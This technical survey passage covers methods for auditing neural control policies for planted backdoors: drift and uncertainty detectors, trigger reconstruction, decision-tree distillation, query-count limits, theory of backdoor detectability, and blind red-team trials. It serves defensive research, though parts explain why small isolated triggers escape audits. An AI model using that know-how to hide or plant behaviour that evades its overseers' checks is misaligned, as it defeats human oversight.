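A simple activation detector runs the policy on ordinary observations and calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of each neuron's output h. For a new observation, it computes |h − m|/s for every neuron and raises an alarm if the values are unusually large. In the 17-neuron network that reproduces the box, the last neuron, G, outputs zero on all ordinary observations, so any nonzero output would be an extreme outlier. But G stays at zero until a run reaches the box, so the detector can't flag it before then.

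*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviews several detectors of this kind. One from 2024 looks for unusual activation patterns in cases where the trigger resembles an ordinary observation. Another, BIRD, removes neurons sensitive to the backdoor and then retrains the policy. Both require access to the policy's parameters and to data known to be free of triggers.

Weight statistics don't require any runs, but they may reveal little about behavior. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) studied small recurrent networks that play a repeated two-player game. A set of 22 summary statistics, including the number of active units, couldn't distinguish networks playing one strategy from networks playing another, or either from a network with shuffled weights. In the example controller, the largest weight is also uninformative once the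 steepness of the box is spread over three layers.

### Drift in action probabilities

*BehaviorGuard* compares a policy's actions with those in clean runs, meaning runs without a trigger. For a policy that chooses among K actions, each time step gets a drift score:

D = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/(sₖ + ε))²

Here pₖ is the probability that the policy gives to action k, and μₖ and sₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The detector then combines the average of D over the whole run with the share of steps where D has a value that is rare in clean runs. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about one clean run in 20 should cause a false alarm.

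The score does not account for the state in which the policy acted. Suppose a version of the example controller chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating, is always certain of its choice, and correctly brakes in 1 percent of ordinary steps. Braking then adds 49.5 to D, whether the car is about to crash or has just entered the box. A ten-minute drive at ten commands a second would include about 60 correct braking commands, so one or two extra commands from the box would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

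The backdoors in *BehaviorGuard* had much larger effects. The tests covered four Atari games, three contests between simulated robots and a set of cooperative tasks. In the contests, the detector caught 88 to 92 percent of triggered episodes with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, based on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per task. It caught only 45 to 52 percent without its additional measure of how abruptly the distribution of drift scores changes from step to step.

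After five high scores in a row during a run, the method can also replace about half of the policy's actions with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. In Breakout, this raised the average game score with the trigger present from 33 to 518, compared with 445 for the clean policy. This correction suits games that unfold in much the same way each time, but the best action for a car 40 seconds into a drive depends on the traffic. The example box would not activate the correction, because the car leaves it after one or two commands.

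*BehaviorGuard* rests on the idea that a backdoored policy has to serve two conflicting goals, which distorts its action probabilities even when no trigger is present. If this were generally true, an auditor could detect a backdoor without activating it. But the distortion varied by environment. The backdoored policies' drift scores were more spread out than the clean policy's in Breakout and more concentrated in a sumo contest. The detection rates for the contests also come from episodes with the trigger present, so they don't show whether the method works without it.

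An auditor who has only the suspect policy would have to use its trigger-free runs as the baseline, so any constant distortion would count as normal. And if a saboteur wrote the box's 17 neurons into a finished policy, there would be no distortion outside the box and its ramp.

### Scoring individual steps

Guo and Huang's detector, PolicyGuard, takes account of the state in which an action occurs. It requires about 20,000 episodes of the suspect policy running in an environment without triggers. A recurrent network turns each observation and action, along with the history before them, into a point in an abstract space. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, then learns to predict the episode's final reward from these points.

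The uncertainty is low near points that the model has already seen and rises with distance. In the simplest case, with one stored point and no noise, it is

U = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

where d is the distance from the stored point and ℓ sets the scale. U is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1ℓ, 0.63 at ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The model needs a complete episode, which isn't available while the policy is still running. PolicyGuard therefore joins the history so far to endings from earlier episodes, calculates the uncertainty for each combination and averages the middle half of the results.

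This method could distinguish braking in the example box from emergency braking. Clean runs contain full braking at small gaps but not under the conditions in the box, so full braking under those conditions could lie far from every stored point. The method requires a run to enter the box.

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games where the trigger was a small image patch and four contests where it was an opponent's movements. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 on the Atari games and 0.859 on the contests. STRIP, an older method, reached 0.900 on the Atari games but needs the probability of every action, whereas PolicyGuard needs only the action taken.

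In the Atari games and contests, the backdoored policies usually took at least seven to ten bad steps before losing. Guo and Huang scored only the first four steps after the trigger, so an alarm could come early enough to prevent the loss.

The false-alarm rate matters more when triggers are rare. In tests against a newer type of backdoor, PolicyGuard flagged 75 percent of triggered steps in Pong and 80 percent in Breakout, but it also flagged about 10 percent of benign steps. At ten commands a second, that is about one false alarm every second. If one command in 6.25 million fell in the example box, there would be about 780,000 false alarms for each correct alarm.

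Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty than benign ones, but the proof assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the stored points, which is most of what an auditor would want to establish. The recurrent network also learns its representation by predicting reward, so it may place two actions close together if they lead to the same reward, even when one is behavior an auditor would want to know about.

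### Reconstructing a trigger

Detectors of the kind described so far wait for a trigger to appear. Trigger reconstruction tries to find one. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers that researchers have adapted to policies, searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that turn an observation x into

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each input. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the original value. For each possible action, an optimizer looks for the smallest mask that makes the policy choose that action across many different observations. If one action needs a much smaller mask than the others, the pattern may be a planted trigger.

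On the example controller, this search would probably find emergency braking rather than the box. Setting the gap close to zero changes only one input and might make the controller brake fully from almost any state, while moving an arbitrary observation into the box means changing all four inputs. Like the falsification tools, the optimizer would also have no slope to follow toward the box.

Neural Cleanse performed only moderately on Guo and Huang's Atari backdoors, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.74. Guo and Huang also tested backdoors in which an ordinary if-statement outside the original network switches to a separate failing policy when the trigger appears. On these backdoors, a version of Neural Cleanse that needs no access to the parameters had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while PolicyGuard averaged 0.868 on the Atari games and 0.878 on the contests.

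Plan2Cleanse, the method of Chen and colleagues, searches for a sequence of actions by another agent that makes the policy fail. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, as adaptive stress testing did, and gives a sequence a high score if the policy earns little reward. To choose the next action, it sometimes samples from all possible actions and otherwise samples from the region closer to the best action so far than to any other action tried. It then replays promising sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

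The experiments included races between simulated ants and between simulated humanoids, and a wireless network in which one malicious phone sends the trigger. Each search could use up to 1,000 episodes. The table shows the percentage of searches that found at least one valid trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains an opponent to find triggers.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
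|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |
| Humanoid race | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
| Wireless network, trigger almost always works | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| Wireless network, trigger works fairly often | 2.0 | 48.4 | 90.6 |
| Wireless network, trigger rarely works | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |

Plan2Cleanse found no valid triggers in clean policies. For the ant, a trigger counted as valid if it lowered the policy's reward by far more than random sequences typically did. For the humanoid, it had to make the robot fall over, and in the wireless network it had to make another phone lose its connection. The detection rate also depends heavily on the trigger, since random actions set off the ant's trigger in more than half of searches.

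For the Atari games, Chen and colleagues divided each image into 49 cells and painted over one cell at a time. If exactly one cell changed the policy's action, that cell received a vote. With a square trigger, the correct cell received 14 of 15 votes from 1,000 images. A clean policy shown images with the trigger produced 18 votes, nine of them for one cell. The difference in vote counts is small. Because some of the images already contained the trigger, the test locates a trigger that the auditor has encountered before.

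Plan2Cleanse needs a simulator and a measurable failure, but not the policy's parameters or clean data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers. For the example box, the reward would hardly change. An auditor could search for unnecessary braking instead, but would have to choose that behavior in advance.

### What the planted backdoors have in common

Researchers tested all three detectors on backdoors they had planted themselves, usually by following published attacks. When the trigger appears, the policy typically takes actions that lose the game or ruin its score. In Guo and Huang's experiments, the bad behavior continued until the game ended, which is much easier to notice than a single wrong command followed by normal driving.

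*BehaviorGuard* includes a backdoor designed to keep rewards during training within normal limits. It restored more of the lost performance than BIRD or SHINE, another trigger-reconstruction method. But its measure of success is

(score with the defense − score with the trigger) / (clean score − score with the trigger)

If a trigger doesn't lower the score, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. For example, a trigger might make a robot move a camera toward a particular person without slowing its work. These tests don't show whether the detectors would flag such behavior.

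Accidental faults may differ even more from these backdoors. A policy that behaves oddly in situations its training data barely covered has no second goal to distort its ordinary behavior, and its odd behavior may vary across those situations. *BehaviorGuard* was also less consistent when the trigger caused random actions than when it caused one chosen action. Trials in which auditors don't know the defect are a better test of an undirected audit.

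### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the gap below 0.3?", with an action at the end of each path. A person can read a small tree, and a program can verify it much more easily than a network. Fitting a tree to a network's behavior is a form of distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate a more complex one.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced a well-known method, VIPER, in 2018. It works on policies that choose from a list of actions:

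1. Run the original policy, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Run the tree, and ask the original policy what it would have done in every state the tree reaches.
3. Add these answers to the data and fit a new tree, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

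where V(s) is the future reward expected from the original policy and Q(s, a) is the reward expected if action a comes first. The minimum is taken over all actions. Running the tree in step 2 matters because its small mistakes can lead to states that the original policy rarely visits.

A tree fitted to ordinary driving would almost certainly omit the example box. If no recorded state lies in the box, the data give no reason to include a question about it. Even if one of a million recorded states did lie there, isolating it could take eight questions, two for each input, and would reduce the total squared error by only about 2.25. If the controller's commands have a variance of 0.1, that total starts at about 100,000, so a method that keeps the tree small would leave those questions out. VIPER's weighting wouldn't help much, since a moment of unnecessary braking on an open road does little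 harm.

Testing the tree's accuracy wouldn't reveal the omission either, because a tree that matched the controller everywhere except in the box and its ramp would agree with it on 99.99998 percent of random inputs. Reading the tree or proving it safe would then mislead auditors about the network.

The omission can be useful if the operator runs the tree in place of the network, because the box is then gone. An auditor could also treat the tree as a reference controller and use a verifier to find where the network differs from it by more than a set amount. The box would be one of those places, but a small tree would produce many others because its command changes in steps while the network's varies smoothly.

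### Reading the role of each neuron

*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) fits a separate decision tree to each neuron in a compact network, rather than imitating the whole policy. The tree predicts the neuron's output from the state of the robot and its surroundings. Each path through the tree is a rule describing when the neuron gives a particular response. A second model predicts the rule from the neuron's output, so an observer can tell what the robot is doing even when its exact state is unknown.

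In one experiment, Wang, Xiao and colleagues used networks that steer a simulated car along a lane from camera images. They described the car's state by its distance from the lane centre and its heading error. One neuron responded differently depending on whether the car was near the centre, to the left or to the right, with finer distinctions on the right. The rules for this neuron used thresholds such as 0.2 metres from the centre and 0.1 radians of heading error.

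In a simulated running task, one neuron's output followed the phases of the gait. Another neuron was most active when the robot was about to trip or flip forward, and Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures. This result is useful for an audit because it connects a neuron with a dangerous situation that the robot encountered.

The rules reflect only behavior that occurred in the recorded runs, and some of that behavior may be too complicated for a readable tree. In the driving experiment, the networks averaged between four and six rules per neuron, with about two conditions in each rule, whereas describing the example box takes eight conditions. The rules are also limited to the chosen state variables. If a car swerved whenever it saw a certain billboard, rules about lane position and heading could describe the swerve but not its cause. Each tree also uses only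 one time step at a time, so the trees don't represent triggers that depend on a sequence of events.

### Tracing larger mechanisms

Many studies of game-playing networks have found where a network represents concepts, such as the position of a piece, without explaining how it uses them to choose a move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further with a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

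The network stores its plan as grids of numbers, with one value for each square of the puzzle. A high value in a grid means that a box on that square will later move in a particular direction. The network's weights extend the planned paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a path reaches an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can develop.

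This explains how a network trained only by trial and error can plan ahead, but it doesn't rule out another mechanism that overrides the plan in a few unusual puzzles. To rule that out, a researcher would have to account for every part of the network that can affect the next move, not just the parts active in typical games.

Crayton's experiments came closer to a complete account, though each network had only 1,218 weights. A language model received the weights and had to write out the program the network implemented, as a list of internal states and the action in each. It succeeded in 62 of 66 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the program matched the network on every possible sequence of ten moves by the opponent, so a successful program had to include any hidden behavior that appeared within ten moves.

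The same model did much worse at finding faults. Crayton changed the action in one state of a good policy and told the model that the network contained such a fault. The model identified when the network first goes wrong in five of 18 attempts, and repaired the fault in four. In a separate task, it had worked out the best possible policy in all 20 attempts, so it may have struggled to compare what a network does with what it should do. Crayton used one medium-sized open model, and stronger models might do better.

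For networks this small, tests without access to the weights also work well. In one experiment, a simple search recovered all eight programs from the network's behavior on 256 inputs, and Crayton notes that better methods exist. Reading weights would be more valuable for policies too large to test this way. Crayton describes work by Takehi and colleagues in which a language model repaired a policy with 171,664 weights. However, that policy had failed in every episode, and the model received a recording of one failure.

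A newer line of research tries to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms automatically. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product UᵢVᵢᵀ is a simple matrix that responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. The remainder Δ contains whatever these matrices don't capture. The matrices are trained so that only a few matter for any given input, and removing any combination of the others barely changes the network's output. During training, an optimizer searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, so the matrices are less likely to pass this test by accident.

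In a language model with 67 million parameters, the method produced about 10,000 pieces that were in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents an earlier version of the method and applies it to toy models. No published work appears to apply the method to a control policy.

Applying it to the example controller would have the same problem as the decision trees. The method measures how important each piece is on the data it is given. If none of the data enter the box, the weights that produce the hidden behavior never matter, and nothing in training favors collecting them into one readable piece. They could end up in Δ, which the method always treats as unimportant. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) saves computation by recovering only the mechanisms used on a chosen set of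 data, so an auditor would need to choose data that trigger the hidden behavior.

### Neurons that never switch

Data from ordinary runs can still provide a clue to what lies outside them. In the 17-neuron version of the example controller, G is silent on every test that misses the box and its ramp. An auditor who notices this can ask which inputs would activate it. According to the weights, G is positive only if

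g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ > 3

where each g depends on one input and never exceeds 1. All four must therefore be positive, and the weights and constants of the earlier neurons give the interval in which each one is. The auditor can calculate the location of the box from these intervals, run the controller there and see it brake. No test had to hit the box by chance, and the auditor didn't need a rule about braking.

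However, a neuron can be silent for reasons other than hidden behavior. Trained ReLU networks often contain neurons that no input can activate, and these have no effect. Other neurons have a legitimate purpose that the tests didn't cover. For example, a neuron that responds to skidding would be silent if all the test drives took place on dry roads. The auditor has to find an input that activates the neuron and then judge the resulting command, which again requires telling a fault from a correct response.

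A policy without silent neurons isn't necessarily safe either. The version of the controller that replaces G with σ(S + 1) and σ(3 − S), where S = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄, has none. The neuron σ(3 − S) switches off only when S reaches 3, on the inner part of the ramp, so a neuron that is always active on ordinary data can be as informative as one that is always silent. Investigating σ(S + 1) wouldn't help find hidden behavior, because S is never negative and the neuron therefore stays active on every input.

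In a larger network, finding an input that switches a given neuron can be as hard as other verification problems, and there may be hundreds of neurons to check. A trigger region could also depend on an unusual combination of neurons that each switch often in ordinary driving, so none of them would stand out individually.

Internal access can therefore let an auditor find hidden behavior without triggering it when the network is small enough to analyze completely, or when the behavior depends on a few conspicuous neurons. Such access doesn't help if code outside the network produces the behavior. In Guo and Huang's tests with an if-statement, an auditor who examined only the original policy's weights would have found nothing wrong. The audit has to include all the code between the sensors and the motors.

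## How many queries an audit needs

Random tests, grids and optimizers all need millions of queries to find the example box reliably. If a policy shows no sign of its hidden behavior elsewhere, there is a limit on how well any search method can do by running the policy and looking at its actions. Shihab and colleagues calculated this limit for reinforcement learning, where many different policies can earn almost the same reward.

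### One odd branch among many

Suppose every run of a simulated task starts in the same place and then enters one of M branches at random. Each branch is a long chain of states, and every action earns the same reward. There are M possible policies, one for each branch. Each policy takes an unusual action all along its own branch and the ordinary action everywhere else. They all earn the highest possible reward, so an auditor can't tell from the reward which policy is in use.

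The auditor can name any state and learn exactly what the policy would do there. A query on the odd branch identifies the policy, while a query on any other branch rules out only that branch. If all M policies are equally likely, n queries on different branches find the odd one with probability n/M. If they all miss, the auditor has to guess among the remaining M − n branches. The chance of success is therefore at most

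n/M + (M − n)/M × 1/(M − n) = (n + 1)/M

Using earlier answers to choose the next query doesn't help, because every answer is the same until the auditor finds the branch.

| Branches | Queries for 90% success |
|---|---|
| 16 | 14 |
| 64 | 57 |
| 256 | 230 |
| 1,024 | 921 |

Shihab and colleagues call this number of queries exponential because they measure the variety of policies in bits. Specifying one of 1,024 policies takes 10 bits, and each further bit doubles the queries needed.

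Angluin made an older form of this argument in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), showing that finding one hidden item among N can take N − 1 questions if each question covers only one item.

### Why many policies can still be easy to tell apart

Now suppose a robot has to cross an 8 × 8 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. It needs seven moves right and seven moves down, in any order, so there are 3,432 shortest routes, all of which earn the same reward. That is more than three times as many policies as in the largest branch example, but 14 queries are enough to identify the route. The auditor asks what the policy does in the first square, follows that move to the next square and asks again. Half of the routes start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer rules out 1,716 routes.

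An audit is therefore hard only if many distinct policies earn close to the best reward and their differences are visible at only a few states. Shihab and colleagues measure the second condition by a number b, the largest number of the M policies for which a query at any one state may give an unusual answer. The chance of success after n queries is then at most (nb + 1)/M, so the number of queries needed grows as M/b. The value of b is 1 in the branch example and at least 1,716 in the grid.

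The first condition is common. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that a task can have several optimal policies, which typically visit different states or take different actions. It is less clear how often trained policies meet the second condition, since Shihab and colleagues designed the branch example to satisfy it. A saboteur would try to satisfy it too, because any sign of the trigger at other inputs would help an auditor.

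### When the auditor sees only sampled actions

Some policies choose their actions at random, and a query shows only the action chosen. Suppose there are M states where a trigger might be. At an ordinary state, the policy takes a certain action with probability 0.5. At the trigger, if there is one, the probability is slightly higher. Shihab and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed to tell whether a trigger exists grows at least as fast as M/β, where

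β = Σ p₀(a) ln(p₀(a)/p₁(a))

Here p₀(a) and p₁(a) are the probabilities of action a at an ordinary state and at the trigger. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one sample from the trigger reveals. The factor M appears because the auditor doesn't know which state is the trigger and has to spread the samples over all of them.

The paper tabulates a case with M = 64 candidate states in which the trigger raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.52. It gives a scale of 160,000 samples, which is M divided by the square of the increase in probability (64/0.02²). This is a rough guide because it leaves out constant factors. Dividing M by the divergence β, which is about 0.0008, gives about 80,000. With the constants from the proof, an audit needs at least about 71,000 samples to keep the sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities to a third or less. A practical test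 that scans all 64 states and keeps false alarms rare would need about 3.3 million.

When the signal is strong, M/β can be far below the number of samples an audit needs. Shihab and colleagues applied it to a policy trained on a simplified version of the game Breakout, with a trigger that swaps the policy's usual action for a worse one. For 1,000 candidate screens, M/β is 278 samples. That many samples can cover at most 278 screens, so an auditor would probably miss the one that sets off the trigger. Meeting the same limit on errors would take at least 667 samples, and they estimate that a practical scan would take 9,577.

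### The limit for the example controller

The example controller always gives the same command for the same input, so the noise-free bound applies. Suppose the auditor knows that the box fills one of 6.25 million equal cells, and nothing else about the controller indicates which one. If each query tests one cell, the auditor needs 0.9 × 6,250,000 − 1, or about 5.6 million, queries to succeed with 90 percent probability. Random sampling needs about 14 million because it tests some cells more than once. A grid tests each cell only once, so no other way of choosing queries needs fewer here.

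The result changes only moderately if the box can sit anywhere and the auditor also recognizes its ramp. Each query then rules out about one four-millionth of the possible positions, so a 90 percent chance of success takes at least 3.6 million queries.

A search can do better only if other inputs give hints. The searches that beat KataGo and found rare falls in the simulated humanoid had them, because weaker versions of those policies failed in related ways.

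Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proved a similar limit for triggers scattered at random over a fraction ε of all inputs. However an auditor chooses m queries, the chance that any of them hits a trigger is at most mε. Srivastava also considered triggers that are rarer in testing than in use, such as snow for a car whose owner lives in a snowy region. Let δ be the fraction of inputs in use that are triggers, and L the difference in failure rate between triggers and other inputs. After m random tests, any estimate of the failure rate in use has an average error of at least

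(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for either a safe car or one with the hidden fault. If one test input in a million involves snow, the owner drives only in snow and the faulty car always fails there, 100,000 tests still leave an error of at least 0.23.

The figure of 5.6 million applies to an auditor who has to find the box. Shihab and colleagues set a more lenient standard, which requires the auditor to describe how often the policy takes each action in each state, with a total error of at most 1/H, where H is the effective length of a run in steps. If the car spends 0.00000016 of its time in the box, an auditor whose description leaves out the box would pass unless H were above 6.25 million steps, or about a week of driving at ten commands a second. Angluin found a similar gap. Identifying one hidden string of n binary digits exactly can take 2ⁿ − 1 questions, but the number of random examples needed for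 an answer that is wrong on a small fraction of inputs grows only in proportion to n.

### What escapes the limit

The limit applies when each query reveals the policy's action at one state. Angluin also studied a more powerful query, in which the learner proposes a complete description and receives either a confirmation or a counterexample. If the learner always proposes what the majority of the remaining candidates would do, each counterexample eliminates at least half of them, so ten queries are enough for 1,024 candidates. In the branch example, the auditor needs only one query, proposing that the policy takes the ordinary action everywhere, because the counterexample lies on the odd branch.

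An auditor can answer questions of this kind with a complete verifier. One example was the comparison of the example controller with a trusted reference, where the counterexample lay in the box or on its ramp. The limit doesn't apply to a verifier, which works from the weights, but the auditor still has to supply a good description to compare the policy with.

Access to the parameters can also help estimate how often a rare output occurs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small language models and outputs too rare for random sampling to find. One approach searched for inputs that produce the output, then corrected the estimate for oversampling them. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated it. Both beat random sampling, and the search worked better than the extrapolation. *Estimating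 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, a range that includes the example box's probability. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, so a one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The example controller has no such steps, because its command stays at 0.5 right up to the ramp. The methods in both papers also require someone to specify the rare output in advance.

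Training could narrow the set of possible policies before the audit begins. Shihab and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward:

reward − λ × distance from a trusted policy

The distance compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. Suppose the trusted policy earns the best possible reward, and training gets within α of the best penalized score. No policy can earn a higher reward than the trusted one, so the penalty is at most α and the distance is at most α/λ, where λ is the penalty weight. Shihab and colleagues checked this on all 252 shortest routes across a 6 × 6 grid, with α = 0.01. A penalty weight of 0.02 left 16 routes, 0.05 left two, and 0.10 left only the trusted route.

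Penalizing distance from the trusted policy would do little about the example box. The box changes the distance by only 0.00000016, so even with a weight of 100 it would add less than 0.00002 to the penalty. The penalty removes policies that often behave differently from the trusted one, but the hidden behavior here is almost never active.

The policy's owner could also share the work, even if the auditor doesn't trust the owner. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can check an owner's claim about an average, such as a failure rate. In a simple version, the owner reports the results for a large set of inputs that the auditor chose, and the auditor reruns a few of them. To check a rate to within g, the auditor then needs on the order of 1/g evaluations instead of 1/g², or roughly 100 instead of 10,000 for a precision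 of 0.01. But detecting the example box from an average requires a precision of about 0.00000016, which takes roughly 6.25 million evaluations, as many as the full grid.

An auditor can't get around the limit without assuming something about the hidden behavior or how it got there. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that no backdoor detector can work against every possible adversary, except when the data can take very few values. They note that detectors can still succeed in specific scenarios. An undirected audit might assume, for example, that a trigger region is small and isolated or that a trusted policy doesn't share it.

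### Recognizing a trigger with the parameters

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender with full access to a policy's parameters can recognize a trigger. They studied functions that give yes-or-no answers, in a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a probability distribution over inputs.
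2. Chance picks one input from this distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives a different answer at the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

Whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions available to the attacker. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

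The defender's winning strategy is to train a new function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labelled with the suspect function's answers. A sample of this size has about an 80 percent chance of missing every input where the suspect function differs from the original, so the new function usually learns the original behavior. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input in question, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. This defense uses a weakness of distillation, which is that a copy trained on limited data tends to leave out the hidden behavior.

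For the example controller, the yes-or-no question could be whether the command is below -0.9. Each sample would then have about 1.25 million inputs. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's account of the work, puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. With 10,000 parameters, the defender would be wrong at most about 2 percent of the time. However, the learning algorithm behind this guarantee takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also proved that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn.

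The defender in the game already has the trigger, so the game leaves out the search that makes an audit take so many queries. The strategy would suit a monitor that checks each input as the car drives. In an audit, it could help with the test oracle problem by showing that a command of -1 is out of place, but only after a query had fallen inside the box.

The trigger must also be random, although real saboteurs do choose their triggers. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick any two functions that differ at one input, and there would be no way to tell which was the original. ARC raises a further problem for behavior that arises in training, because a new model trained in a similar way might learn it too.

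Some kinds of policy can be checked with much less work. Suppose the policy is a decision tree with binary inputs, and all inputs are equally likely. Each question halves the share of inputs that can reach a given leaf, the end of a path through the tree. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in 1,000 reaches a leaf that is 20 or more questions deep. A change that affects very few inputs requires such a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, and a random input rarely reaches one in the original. The defender can therefore evaluate the tree once and raise an alarm if the path is unusually long. An auditor could also list all 1,000 leaves, which would reveal the deep ones without any trigger.

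No such general shortcut exists for neural networks. Cryptographic work shows that some planted backdoors are infeasible to detect even with full access to the parameters.

This doesn't apply to every saboteur. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered attackers who can plant a trigger only through the labels of training examples. For such an attack to work, the training procedure has to learn the trigger condition from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the condition too.

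Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacked models recognized it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither set of models did better than chance, so the attacker couldn't plant the condition that the defender couldn't learn.

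The defender still has to obtain the labelled examples. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in a text, and Kaneko used an existing trigger-reconstruction method to find examples. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. For the example box, one random query in 6.25 million would supply an example. Kaneko notes that in practice examples come from deliberately trying to make a model fail or from investigating an incident.

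## Blind trials with planted defects

The limits in the last section apply to policies that show no sign of their hidden behavior on inputs that don't trigger it. Blind trials measure how well auditors do on actual networks. A red team plants a behavior in a model, and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what it is. As with SoundnessBench's planted counterexamples, the right answer is known, so the trial can measure the detection rate.

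### How a blind trial works

Suppose a red team trains 40 versions of the example controller and writes a trigger region into 20 of them, choosing a different place, size and command each time. The blue team receives all 40 in random order and reports which ones misbehave and how. Without the 20 untouched controllers, a blue team could get a perfect score by calling every controller defective. If the blue team identifies 16 of the 20 defective controllers, the detection rate is 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 56 to 94 percent, because there are so few cases.

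The developers of the backdoor detectors described earlier tested them mostly on triggers they had planted. A developer who knows the trigger can adjust thresholds and measurements until the detector finds it, perhaps without noticing how much the result depends on those choices. In a blind trial, the developer has to make those choices before seeing the trigger, which is much closer to the position of an auditor facing behavior that nobody foresaw.

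An audit can also make partial progress. *AuditBench* (2026), which covers language models with planted behaviors, counts a tool's output as useful if it would point an auditor with no prior knowledge toward the right subject.

Even in a well-run trial, the blue team usually knows that there is something to find, and the detection rate applies only to the kinds of defect that the red team thought of planting.

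### Pairs of image networks

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, trained pairs of image classifiers to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as dogs and trucks. The first network in each pair learned from ordinary photographs. For the second, the red team added a small red triangle to the top left corner of 20 percent of the training photographs and labelled those photographs as trucks. On ordinary photographs, the accuracy of the two networks differed by only 0.4 percent on average. The triangle made the second network answer "truck" about 90 percent of the time.

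The blue team had the parameters of both networks and knew that one of them was bad, so guessing would be right half the time. It could also use a series of hints. The vaguest was only that someone had poisoned the training data. Another was that trucks made up 28 percent of the poisoned training set instead of 10 percent. The most helpful was a set of ten images with noisy copies of the triangle.

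The blue team tried five strategies:

- **Noise analysis** added more and more random noise to the photographs and compared each network's loss of accuracy with that of a clean network the blue team had trained itself.
- **MELBO** looked for small changes to a network's internal values that altered its output the most, and compared them with those for the clean network.
- **Model comparison** described the internal values of both networks with a common set of features and looked for features that only one network used.
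- **Integrated gradients** divided a network's output among the pixels by adding up gradients along a path from random noise to the photograph.
- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, is an adversarial attack that changes every pixel by a small amount η in whichever direction makes a chosen wrong class more likely.

For the FGSM test, the blue team calculated

total loss = Σ loss(network(x + η × step towards class t), t)

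over many photographs x, wrong classes t and 15 values of η. A low total means that small changes easily push the network into the wrong class. The blue team expected this of the bad network, so it picked the one with the lower total.

| Strategy | Information about trucks | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| MELBO | none | 43% of 50 pairs |
| Noise analysis | none | 58% |
| Noise analysis | truck hint | 54% |
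| Model comparison | used the scores for trucks | 9 of 15 pairs |
| Integrated gradients, comparing errors | none | 11 of 15 pairs |
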